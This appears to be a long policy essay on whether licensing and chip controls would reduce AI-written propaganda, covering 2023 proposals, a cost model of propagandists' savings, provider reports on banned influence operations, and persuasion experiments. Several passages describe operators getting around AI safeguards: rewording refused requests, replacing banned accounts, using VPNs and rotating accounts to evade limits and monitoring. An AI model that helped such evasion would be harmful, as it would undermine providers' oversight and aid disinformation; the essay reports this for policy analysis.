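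The author deliberately left small users alone, arguing that a company with 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips poses far less risk than one with 140,000. Inspectors could usually skip the smaller company, and consumer graphics cards would need no approval. The author conceded that people might try to train a model across many home computers, but thought doing this efficiently over the internet would be very difficult.

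Readers raised two objections. Some computers handle secrets and must never connect to the internet, so they could not receive a signal. And whoever controlled the signal could switch off any large installation, including one that ran critical infrastructure. Other participants solved the first problem with a licence file for a particular chip, with an expiry date, that staff could carry to an isolated machine. But the regulator could still shut down the chips by refusing to renew the file.

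Neither the author nor the readers who replied mentioned misinformation. One of the joke forms in the post includes a question about whether the developer's model is going to kill everyone, which suggests the harm they had in mind was human extinction.

### Labels for fakes and controls on foreign customers

When these proposals address false content, they usually call for labels. The Future of Life Institute brief covers the subject only in its seventh and last recommendation, which calls for standards that would let a reasonable person tell whether online content is synthetic, and for laws requiring chatbots to identify themselves. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted Congress to prohibit AI-driven election interference and to require watermarks or similar technical disclosures for deepfakes. None of these measures requires control over chips.

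Microsoft's blueprint follows the same pattern. Brad Smith, the company's president, wrote in the foreword that measures against using AI to deceive the public would benefit democracy. The blueprint's later pages call for labels on AI-made video and audio, and announce a service that attaches a signed record of origin to images and videos from two Microsoft products. These pages don't propose that licensed data centres look for deepfakes or refuse to make them. The closest connection is the slogan "KY3C", which stands for knowing one's cloud, customers and content. The first two would impose duties on people who supply or use data centres, but "knowing one's content" just means labelling it.

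These labels would also do little about written propaganda, the subject of the January report. Smith told senators in September that people have a right to know when a picture, recording or video comes from AI. He said the written word was "a little more complex", because someone might use AI for a first draft and then make the text their own. Microsoft's labels would therefore miss fake accounts that post short written comments, as would its data-centre licences.

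Smith linked hardware to influence operations at the September hearing. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked how the industry could combat Chinese influence campaigns. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee record, Smith answered that new export controls could help prevent foreign governments from using American AI products for this purpose. He said that a company that checked its customers would know who was abusing its service and be better able to stop them. He added that a "Know Your Cloud" rule would keep AI systems in secure data centres.

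Later in the hearing he described how the controls might fit together. If the United States had doubts about a country but still wanted American technology there, it could allow Nvidia to export chips for use in a trusted company's licensed data centre. That company would check its customers, run the model securely and block certain uses. A propaganda agency that wanted an American model would then have to go through a provider that could identify it and turn it away.

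This is the most plausible link between hardware and propaganda in any of the 2023 proposals, because it concerns people who run models and lets someone refuse them service. But it works only on customers who need the service. Smith himself estimated that Russia was spending more than $1 billion a year on influence operations. A government with that much money could do without an American provider.

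Even Smith proposed hardware measures for only part of the problem. When senators asked about false stories that had followed the Maui wildfires the previous month, he recommended using AI to detect such campaigns and reaching an international agreement to treat them as off limits. He preferred that a doctored video of a presidential candidate be accurately labeled rather than removed. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, suggested that cameras and audio recorders sign authentic recordings so that people could verify them.

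Some later hardware proposals did not cite misinformation as a harm. In 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of the hardware used for the most advanced AI. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the announcement from Reed's office, justifies the proposal by citing biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. A paper from the Institute for Law and AI that year, however, links hardware licensing to personalised misinformation.

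### Five people with a downloaded model

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked the witnesses in September how anyone could know who was loading a small finished model onto a device that was no longer online. He was thinking of models that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction, but the same difficulty applies to models that produce propaganda.

None of the witnesses had a way to find such a user. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor who had urged the senators to avoid "half measures", agreed that there were limits to what anyone could know. He feared that tracking every AI system from start to finish would require unprecedented surveillance and still fail. Dally said that most models, even very large ones, would fit on a large USB drive, which can be checked from their file sizes. His broader claim that no country controls a chokepoint in AI calls for more caution, because his employer,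 Nvidia, profits from selling chips widely.

Smith pointed again to banking, where he said customer checks had done a lot of good even though they had not stopped all criminal payments. The comparison is much weaker for a downloaded model, because a criminal moving money through the banking system must deal with a bank that can ask questions, while the five people in the example run their model without dealing with any company.

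The rules for training would not affect the group, because it is not training anything. If it moved its model to the cloud and spent $5,000 on chips, that would be about one ten-thousandth of the $50 million that Egan and Heim associated with their threshold. The green-light scheme would not apply to its gaming cards. One reader of the LessWrong post suggested capping the memory of graphics cards for enthusiasts, with a new limit every year. That would affect home users, since a card's memory restricts the size of the model it can hold. The author was wary, partly because manufacturers might redesign their products to get round any technical definition and partly because consumers would notice the restrictions far more. A cap on new cards would also not affect the group's existing computers.

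The Future of Life Institute brief discusses models that escape their developer's control. In early March 2023 someone leaked LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared only with approved users, and anyone could then copy it. The institute proposed that governments require developers to put an identifying mark in a model's weights, to make it possible to trace a leak and take legal action. The mark might deter future leakers, but it would not disable copies already in circulation, and it would be irrelevant to a model that its developer had chosen to publish.

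Licensing could affect the group indirectly, by changing which models it can download. Microsoft's plan would restrict this most. If a developer may deploy a highly capable model only in licensed data centres, it presumably may not publish the weights, since anyone could then run the model elsewhere. The group would then be unable to use the best future models. However, Microsoft did not want to regulate the many less capable models that already existed, so the group could keep using one of those. Blumenthal and Hawley's outline does not mention published weights, so its effect would depend on the conditions the oversight body attached to a licence.

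The table sets out the proposals in order of date. The last column gives the effect on the five people in the example.

| Proposal (2023) | Hardware covered | Training or running | Who would enforce it | Weight of misinformation | Effect on the small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March | Large pools of computing power | Training | AI laboratories, or governments if they refused | First of four worries, with no stated link to hardware | Keeps its model; better ones might arrive later |
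| Future of Life Institute brief, April | AI chips, data centres and cloud computing | Mostly training | Governments, with help from chip and cloud companies | Opens the brief, but the remedy is labelling | Keeps its model; better ones might arrive later |
| Altman's testimony, May | None directly | Depends on the licence | An American or global agency | A theme of the hearing | Depends on whether licensed developers could publish weights |
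| Microsoft blueprint, May | Data centres for highly capable models and critical infrastructure | Both | A new regulator, with help from data-centre operators | Discusses deepfakes, but the remedy is labelling | Might lose access to the best future models |
| *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, June | Data-centre GPUs | Both, but aimed at large training runs | A regulator, through Nvidia's drivers | None | None, as gaming cards are exempt |
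| Outline from Senator Blumenthal's office, September | Exports of AI hardware to adversaries | Licences for developing models and for high-risk uses | An independent oversight body | Covers election interference and deepfakes, with separate remedies | Depends on whether licensed developers could publish weights |
| Smith's answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, September | Exported chips and the data centres that use them | Mainly running | Government, with help from cloud companies | A direct answer to a question about influence campaigns | None, as it needs no provider |
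| Egan and Heim, October | Cloud chips, above the scale of GPT-4's training | Training | Department of Commerce, through cloud companies | A passing mention | None, as it is far below the threshold |

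## What a language model saves a propagandist

The argument for hardware controls starts from the premise that language models make influence operations cheaper or better. The claim about cost is easier to test because it depends on wages, working speeds and the price of computing. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) compares paying people to write short social media posts with paying them to check a model's drafts. It gives the full calculation behind Musser's CSET summary. He knew of only one earlier public attempt to model such costs, and it mostly concerned faked images and sound.

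The calculation covers only producing text. A propagandist still has to open fake accounts, keep platforms from closing them and find an audience, and for some operations this work costs more than the writing.

### The cost of one usable post

Without AI, each post in a campaign costs w/L_h, where w is the hourly wage and L_h is the number of posts a person writes in an hour. If a writer earns $20 an hour and writes ten posts an hour, each post costs $2.00.

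With a language model, the same person prompts it, reads the drafts, throws out the bad ones and lightly edits the rest. Let L_r be the number of drafts the person can get through in an hour, c the computing cost of each draft, and p the share of drafts good enough to post. A draft costs w/L_r + c. Getting one usable post takes 1/p drafts on average, so its cost is:

(w/L_r + c) / p

The model saves money if this is less than the cost of writing by hand:

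(w/L_r + c) / p < w/L_h

Computing is usually so cheap compared with labour that c is close to zero. Without it, the wage cancels out and the condition becomes:

L_r/L_h > 1/p

A language model saves the propagandist money only if a worker can review enough drafts to find a usable one in less time than it takes to write a post. Suppose a worker paid $20 an hour can review 50 drafts an hour, and half of them are usable. Each draft costs $0.40 to review, so a usable post costs $0.80, which is 60 per cent less than the $2 it costs to write one. Because reviewing is five times as fast as writing, the propagandist breaks even when one draft in five is usable, or p = 0.2.

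The table shows how the cost of a usable post changes with the reviewer's speed and the model's reliability. The wage is still $20, computing is free, and a post written by hand costs $2.00.

| Drafts reviewed per hour | 10% usable | 25% usable | 50% usable | 75% usable | 100% usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $10.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 | $1.33 | $1.00 |
| 50 | $4.00 | $1.60 | $0.80 | $0.53 | $0.40 |
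| 100 | $2.00 | $0.80 | $0.40 | $0.27 | $0.20 |

Most of the saving comes from the first improvements in a model's reliability. For someone who reviews 50 drafts an hour, going from 25 to 50 per cent reliability saves 80 cents a post, while going from 75 to 100 per cent saves only 13 cents. Slow reviewing can eliminate the saving, as it does at 20 drafts an hour with a model that is right half the time. Reliability and reviewing speed also affect each other, since a reviewer who edits more carefully can rescue more drafts but gets through fewer.

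The same formula gives a rough idea of how much a chip shortage would have to raise the price of computing to make a propagandist give up on AI. In the example with 50 drafts an hour and half of them usable, c would have to reach 60 cents a draft, which is 25 times Musser's highest estimate of 2.4 cents. At 2.4 cents, computing would raise the cost of a post from 80 cents to about 85. A smaller price increase could deter operators who pay very low wages. In the cheapest case Musser considered, a person could write a post for about 6 cents, so a computing cost of 2.4 cents a draft would matter a good deal.

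### Estimates from Russian operations

Musser took the numbers for the formula from a few press reports about Russian propaganda work. They included job advertisements for the Internet Research Agency from 2014 and 2015, and a reporter's account of a 2022 job interview at Cyber Front Z, an outfit with apparent links to the agency. Wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars. Cyber Front Z expected 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour, while the agency required only about five or six tweets an hour from its Twitter staff. The average labor cost across these ranges was $0.44 a post.

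Nobody had measured how fast propagandists review drafts, so Musser borrowed figures from studies of programmers who used AI to complete their code. Those figures implied that people review two to ten times as fast as they write. This review speed is his weakest input, and it accounts for most of the uncertainty about where savings begin. To estimate computing costs, he assumed 40 tokens a post and used the prices that the AI companies OpenAI and Cohere charged in June 2023. He allowed for costs up to ten times higher for operators with their own machines.

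He drew 10,000 random combinations of these values. On average, a model started to save money once about 25 per cent of its drafts were usable, with a 95 per cent range of 12 to 51 per cent. A highly reliable model could cut the cost of writing by up to 70 per cent. For a campaign of ten million posts and a model whose drafts were usable 75 per cent of the time, the average saving was $3 million, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

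Few known campaigns are that large. In the data that Twitter published on operations it removed between October 2018 and December 2021, only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey seem to have passed ten million tweets. The data had long gaps, so the true totals were probably higher. But some of the biggest campaigns already used simple automation, such as accounts that posted verses from the Quran, and a language model would save little labour there. $3 million is also a modest sum for a large state, about 0.3 per cent of the $1 billion a year that Microsoft's president told senators Russia was spending on influence operations.

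Savings on text make even less difference if text is a small part of the budget. If writing takes up a fifth of a campaign's costs, a 60 per cent saving on writing reduces the total by 12 per cent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user who worked on proposals for Rybar, a pro-Russian media network with about 1.4 million subscribers to its main Telegram channel. The most ambitious project had an annual budget of up to $600,000, and the proposals included a team of local agents and large public events in Africa, expenses that cheaper tweets would hardly affect.

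The same user's tweets show how much reach depends on the account that posts them. ChatGPT wrote seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. One, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. A language model can supply text to an operator who already controls popular accounts, but it does not supply the followers.

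However, Musser's calculation may understate what a model is worth, because it leaves out improvements in quality, such as more varied wording and fewer mistakes in foreign languages. A website that OpenAI investigated in 2026 referred to "the Svetofor coalition" in an article about Germany. "Svetofor" is Russian for traffic light, and Germans call one alliance of parties the traffic-light coalition. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) attributes the phrase to machine translation from a Slavic language and notes that ChatGPT had not written the site's articles. A good language model would probably have avoided the mistake.

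### What monitoring can add to the price

Musser treated the risk of a ban from an API provider as an extra cost. If the provider has a chance λ of catching the user on any given draft, and getting back in after a ban costs P, then monitoring adds an average of λP to the cost of each draft and λP/p to the cost of each usable post, where p is the share of drafts that are usable.

Musser assumed that a banned user needed between half an hour and two hours of staff time to set up a new account. At $20 an hour, the midpoint of that range costs $25. If the company detects one draft in a thousand, the cost of a post in the earlier example rises from $0.80 to $0.85; if it detects one in a hundred, the cost rises to $1.30. At about 2.4 per cent, a post costs as much as one written by hand. Musser estimated that for a model with 75 per cent reliability, a company would have to detect about 4 per cent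 of drafts to deter misuse completely.

Monitoring can add much less to the propagandist's costs once an open-weight model is available to download. Suppose the open model is 90 per cent as reliable as the company's, so that 45 per cent of its drafts are usable instead of 50. A usable post then costs $0.89 with the open model. The company's monitoring can add no more than 9 cents to the price of a usable post before the propagandist switches, a limit it reaches when it detects about one draft in 560. Without the open model, monitoring could have added up to $1.20.

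Musser estimated that the maximum cost of monitoring to a propagandist in this situation was under $250,000 across ten million posts. Later in the paper he gives $740,000 for a case where the closed model is 75 per cent reliable and the open one 70 per cent. That figure is hard to reconcile with his equation, which gives about $96,000 with average inputs, so the estimate of under $250,000 is safer to use.

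The gap between 9 cents and $1.20 is a reason to consider rules that keep future models' weights private, such as Microsoft's plan to confine highly capable models to licensed data centres. Providers' monitoring would hurt propagandists much more if they had no good open model to use instead. But propagandists can keep the open models they already have, so the rules would give providers more leverage only over work that those models do badly, which probably does not include short posts.

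### Training a model for propaganda

Limits on training would directly affect only propagandists who train large models themselves, and Musser found that even governments would rarely have a financial reason to do so.

He considered a propagandist who spends $600 to fine-tune an open model until 85 per cent of its drafts are usable. He took the figure of $600 from a Stanford project that had cheaply brought an open model close to GPT-3.5's performance. After about 130,000 posts, the fine-tuned model became cheaper than an equally good commercial model whose provider detected one draft in a thousand. For a smaller campaign, it would be cheaper to pay for API access and put up with the bans.

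He then supposed that the propagandist could train a new model whose drafts were always usable for $4.6 million, one estimate of GPT-3's training cost. This became cheaper than the $600 option only after about 410 million posts, with a range of 82 million to 1.1 billion, because the better model saves so little on each post. In the $20 example with 50 drafts an hour, a post costs 47 cents at 85 per cent reliability and 40 cents at 100 per cent. Recovering $4.6 million at 7 cents a post takes about 65 million posts, still several times more than Twitter attributed to any country.

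Musser cites an estimate that Chinese officials fabricate 448 million social media comments a year, which might be enough to justify training a model. He doubts that it is, because many scattered officials write the comments and no single office would get the benefit. Anyone who did pay for training would also risk someone releasing a free model of similar quality before the investment paid off.

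A licence requirement or a cap on large training runs would therefore affect propagandists mainly by slowing the improvement of models that other people publish. The table shows that they would lose little. If a cap had permanently frozen open models at 85 per cent reliability, the propagandist in the example would have missed at most 7 cents in further savings per post.

That reasoning fails if a better model makes the reviewer unnecessary, because the propagandist then pays only for computing. At OpenAI's 2023 price for GPT-4, a 40-token post would cost about a quarter of a cent. A supporter of limits on training could reasonably argue that the limits should aim to delay such a model.

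### Assumptions that no longer hold

In 2023 Musser thought that few operators would choose to run a campaign without human review, except perhaps to flood a discussion with distracting posts. By 2026 some were running campaigns with almost no human review. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. In one, a single person in rural Bangladesh ran a program called "fake_news_3.py", which requested batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Another script scheduled the resulting videos on YouTube up to a month ahead. The operator produced at least 300 false stories in support of the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024, and needed to do little once the system was running.

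A French advertising agency, LKM Company, automated on a larger scale, using Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. The prompts specified the format, length and number of links so that software could publish the results directly. The model often rewrote the same real news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Most of the articles attracted little visible attention, although Anthropic says it interrupted the operation before it could build an audience.

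It is therefore too late to delay basic forms of unsupervised propaganda. The nine operations used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. More capable models might still let propagandists automate the long, persuasive conversations that Goldstein and colleagues worried about. According to SecurityBrief US, Google said in its September 2026 threat report that it had not seen interactive AI bots work in a live influence campaign.

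Language models also reduce costs that Musser left out of his 2023 model, in which AI only wrote posts. The Turkish company behind a Malaysian operation used Claude to build software for managing about a thousand fake X accounts. The software made new accounts look normal for a while before using them, and regularly changed the internet addresses they connected from. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic had Claude write employment contracts and draw up criteria for scoring radio staff. The savings on accounts and administration could now exceed the savings on text, but neither Anthropic nor anyone else has published the figures needed to calculate them.

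Replacing a banned account now takes less work, but premium access has become more expensive on the black market. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes automated systems that register large numbers of accounts and switch between them to get around usage limits. Such a system needs far less than the half-hour of human work that Musser took as his minimum. SecurityBrief US reports that average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026.

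A banned propagandist can also lose much more than an account. Anthropic traced LKM's 70 sites to one operator through their shared hosting, and passed the sites' addresses to other companies. If losing such a network costs $5,000, a one-in-10,000 chance of detection per draft adds $1.00 to the cost of each usable post in the earlier example. The total of $1.80 is still below the cost of writing by hand, but about twice the cost of using the open model. Better investigations therefore give careful operators more reason to use a model that nobody monitors instead of a commercial one.

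The computing prices are the most obviously dated part of Musser's paper, but he found that computing costs had little influence on any of his main results. GPT-3.5 was already 30 times cheaper to run than GPT-4 when he wrote, and further price cuts mostly strengthen those results.

### Closing an account or withholding a chip

AI companies now regularly publish accounts of the influence operations they ban, so their enforcement can be compared with control over hardware. A provider can refuse one request or remove one customer while everyone else goes on using the model. It can also act before the propaganda reaches a social network. In the Central African case, the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources. The Malaysian operator responded to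 refusals by asking for the same thing in milder words. Refusals like these lower p, the share of usable drafts, and use up staff time, but both operations continued after them and were banned later.

A propagandist may go ahead with a campaign even after a provider refuses to help. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit the politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, and OpenAI concluded that the operators had gone ahead without its models. The user's other reports mentioned hundreds of staff and Chinese open-weight models on local machines. The campaign did badly. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of its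 accounts within days.

Losing ChatGPT was therefore an inconvenience for a large organisation. How much chip restrictions would hinder operators who run their own models depends on how much hardware they need. Export controls also don't stop people abroad from using a model that runs on a provider's chips in an American data centre. OpenAI blocks access from China, but two groups of Chinese users reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how they used it to write posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills and attacking American tariffs.

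These users could presumably have chosen a Chinese open-weight model, and OpenAI could not determine why they didn't. Musser had suggested in 2023 that propagandists might settle for whatever was easiest to use, even if another option was cheaper. If many do, closing accounts will stop more of them than his cost model predicts, because they may not bother to set up their own model after a ban.

Some banned operators come back. The Bangladeshi operator went through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expected the people behind that operation to try again. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a banned operation, probably Russian, that returned and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video generators. A ban by one provider does little to stop such a group unless other providers also know what to look for. Some providers now share this information.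 A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a Kenyan operator who had been requesting political tweets in batches of exactly 50.

Account bans make propaganda more expensive mainly for people a company has investigated, whereas a chip shortage would raise prices for everyone who uses computing. The earlier calculation suggests that the shortage would have to be extreme before most propagandists noticed. Bans work best on small operators who depend on commercial services, so the case for hardware controls would have to rest on their effect on other propagandists, chiefly states and organised groups that can run models independently.

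### What providers cannot see

Providers' reports are poor evidence about that second group. OpenAI learned about the Chinese team's local models only because one member used ChatGPT to edit reports that mentioned them, and OpenAI could not confirm that the team used them.

Even when the propagandist is a customer, the provider may see only part of the operation. The Russian group behind the "Svetofor" website used ChatGPT mainly to advertise the site on social media. The site posed as an Israeli research institute and rated countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. In a sample of 36 articles linked to its supposed experts, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. OpenAI found all this by following links in the promotional posts. If the group had written those posts without ChatGPT, OpenAI might never have found the site.

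Anthropic also cannot see what happens to text after it leaves the service, so it relies on public sources and other companies to find out. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had not found the influence material that people made with Gemini, Google's own model, in public. Operators' own records are unreliable because operators have clients or superiors to impress. The Malaysian software displayed view counts in the millions that Anthropic could not verify.

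The published cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones, and none of the companies can count the operations it missed. A rise in bans could mean that more propagandists are using AI, or that investigators are getting better at finding them. The companies also have reputations and political interests to protect. OpenAI's June 2026 report concerned criticism of the data centres the company depends on and false claims about its security, and it presented American AI infrastructure as a foundation of "democratic AI". The report's evidence about fake accounts may be sound, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in publicising the case.

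Nobody knows what share of operators have moved to models on their own machines, and outside researchers would struggle to find out. That figure would help most in choosing between account bans and hardware controls. OpenAI could trace six tweets by six accounts to a single prompt because it had a record of the prompt. If the same person had used a downloaded model, investigators would have needed other evidence to connect the tweets, or even to establish that a machine had written them.

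## Whether AI-written propaganda changes beliefs

The second premise of the argument for hardware controls is that propaganda affects the people who see it. Otherwise, making it cheaper wouldn't matter. Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers pay people to read a message or talk to a chatbot and then ask for their opinions. Some of these experiments also provide evidence on whether models built with more computing power are more persuasive. If they aren't, limiting the computing power used for training would leave propagandists about as persuasive as they already are.

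### Propaganda articles written by GPT-3

Josh Goldstein, who led the January 2023 report, also ran an early test comparing AI-written text with real propaganda. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, a December 2021 survey of 8,221 American adults. The team started with six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably run by Iran or Russia. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US-Mexico border. For each topic, the team gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the article's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects as style examples. GPT-3 then wrote three new articles on the topic.

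Each participant read articles on two of the six topics and gave an opinion on the main claims of all six. Among people who had not read an article on a topic, 24.4 per cent agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who had read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who had read GPT-3's version.

With a little human work, the machine-written articles became as persuasive as the original propaganda. Removing the two of the 18 articles that had missed the point raised agreement to 45.6 per cent, and better-written prompts raised it to 46.4 per cent. Using better prompts and only the best of the three articles on each topic raised it to 52.7 per cent, more than the original propaganda achieved. But the researchers knew which articles were best only from the survey results, so a propagandist would need to run a survey to select them the same way.

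Participants answered immediately after reading an article they had been paid to read, often on a subject they probably had no firm opinion about. The experiment therefore doesn't show how long the new beliefs lasted, or how many people would have opened the article by choice. It also tested only one model, so it can't show what extra computing power adds. It does show that a model from 2020 already came within four points of human propagandists, which sets a baseline.

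### Model size and single messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared models of different sizes in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), published in a journal in 2025 as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. They had 24 models write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten American political issues, then measured the opinions of 25,982 adults, some of whom had read one of the messages. Messages from a model of average size, with about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. This figure is the average change in how strongly people agreed, not the share who switched sides.

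Each doubling of a model's parameter count added about 0.9 points to its persuasiveness, so going from 100 to 200 billion parameters added no more than going from one to two billion, although it requires far more hardware. In direct comparisons, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters was about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the leading commercial models of the time.

The researchers looked for the reason in features such as message length, emotional language and readability. Only one feature reliably predicted persuasion: whether the message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Small models sometimes failed at this, and once the researchers adjusted for it, size no longer made a significant difference. The leading models already had perfect scores on this measure in 2024, so a propagandist who posts single messages would probably lose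 very little if governments stopped developers from training larger ones. However, the researchers had not trained any model specifically to persuade, and such a model might do better.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

AI persuasion has more room to improve in conversations than in written messages. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of its conversations remained.

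The table compares the gain from more computing power with the gains from other changes. The figures for larger models are projections from the trend across all the models tested.

| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Training with 10 times as much computation | 1.6 |
| Training with 100 times as much computation | 3.2 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
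| Having a second model choose the most persuasive reply (open Llama models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably equal in scale and differed in post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour. Gaining the same 3.5 points from scale alone would take about 160 times as much computation, if the trend continued that far.

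The 1.6-point gain is uncertain for the most advanced models. Among open models that the researchers post-trained in the same way, ten times the computation added 1.8 points. Among commercial models it added only 0.3 points, with a margin of error from -1.2 to +1.9. Grok 3 had the largest estimated training computation in the study but was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 and the newer version of GPT-4o.

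The result that most weakens the case for hardware controls concerns Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model trained with about a fiftieth of the computation estimated for GPT-4o. On its own, it moved opinion by about six points. The researchers then had it write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised the effect to about nine points, the same as for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

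Kobi Hackenburg, the lead researcher, said in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that very small models "can be fine-tuned" to match massive proprietary ones. The experiment's results were slightly different, in that fine-tuning the open models on successful conversations brought no reliable gain, and the improvement came from having another model choose among their replies. That other model was a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations. A propagandist who copied the method exactly would need a similar collection of conversations and would still depend on a provider that could refuse service. An open model might be able to choose the replies too, but the researchers did not test one.

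Models persuaded people mainly by making many checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The methods that produced more claims also tended to produce more false ones. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. False claims did not seem to help because they were false, since telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive.

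### Newer models and fading effects

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the August 2025 experiment, chatbots increased the share of people who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video increased it by 13.5 points. The chatbots had an advantage in this comparison, because the video lasted at most a minute and a typical conversation had seven turns. In the November experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive model and Grok 4 the least.

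These experiments did not confirm the advantage of arguing with facts. Across all models, the instruction to use facts made no clear difference, and it cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. Chen and colleagues concluded that recent gains in general capability had made models much more persuasive. But they did not measure training computation, and better post-training can also make a model more capable, so their result does not show that limiting hardware would have prevented the increase.

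*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who had a record of persuading others, between October 2025 and May 2026. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and prepared in advance. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers were less persuasive than the debaters.

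The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but still lost. They matched it only when the researchers restricted its messages to a human's length and speed, which reduced the number of checkable claims from about 37 a conversation to about 12. This suggests that the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it could deliver, which depends on computing power while the model is running as well as on its training. Someone with slow hardware might therefore be less persuasive, though the researchers changed length and speed together and can't tell which mattered more.

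In September 2026 the researchers surveyed the participants again, typically ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. So one conversation in January would do little to affect a vote in November, but nobody yet knows what repeated conversations would do.

Studies of older models had less striking results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared AI with human persuaders and found practically no difference. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024)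 also found that tailoring did not make GPT-4's messages more persuasive. Argyle's finding about interaction conflicts with the much larger British experiment, so the advantage of conversation may depend on the model or on how researchers set up the exchange.

### A Russian site before and after it adopted AI

DC Weekly was a Russian propaganda site that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 it copied articles from other websites, mostly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators sometimes published the model's notes by mistake, including one explaining that an article favoured Republicans and Trump "in accordance with the provided context".

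*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) used these mistakes to date the change and compared 22,889 articles from before and after it. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, even when compared with the site's more active months, and the articles covered a wider range of topics. The researchers could not rule out that something else had changed at the site at the same time.

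The researchers then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from both periods. Both sets of articles increased agreement with their main claims, the older ones slightly more, but the difference was not significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI therefore let the operators publish more without making each article more persuasive. The researchers did not measure how many of the site's real visitors changed their minds.

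The rewritten news probably served mainly to make the site look genuine. The site's most successful falsehoods were invented stories. Tens of thousands of social media users and some members of the US Congress repeated one that said Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. A notice on one article named the model as GPT-3. If that was right, a ban on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would not have affected the site.

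### Elections from 2024 to 2026

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined uses of AI in 2024 elections around the world in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Half were not deceptive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. The security specialist Bruce Schneier agreed in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* and added that people share political content partly to signal which side they are on.

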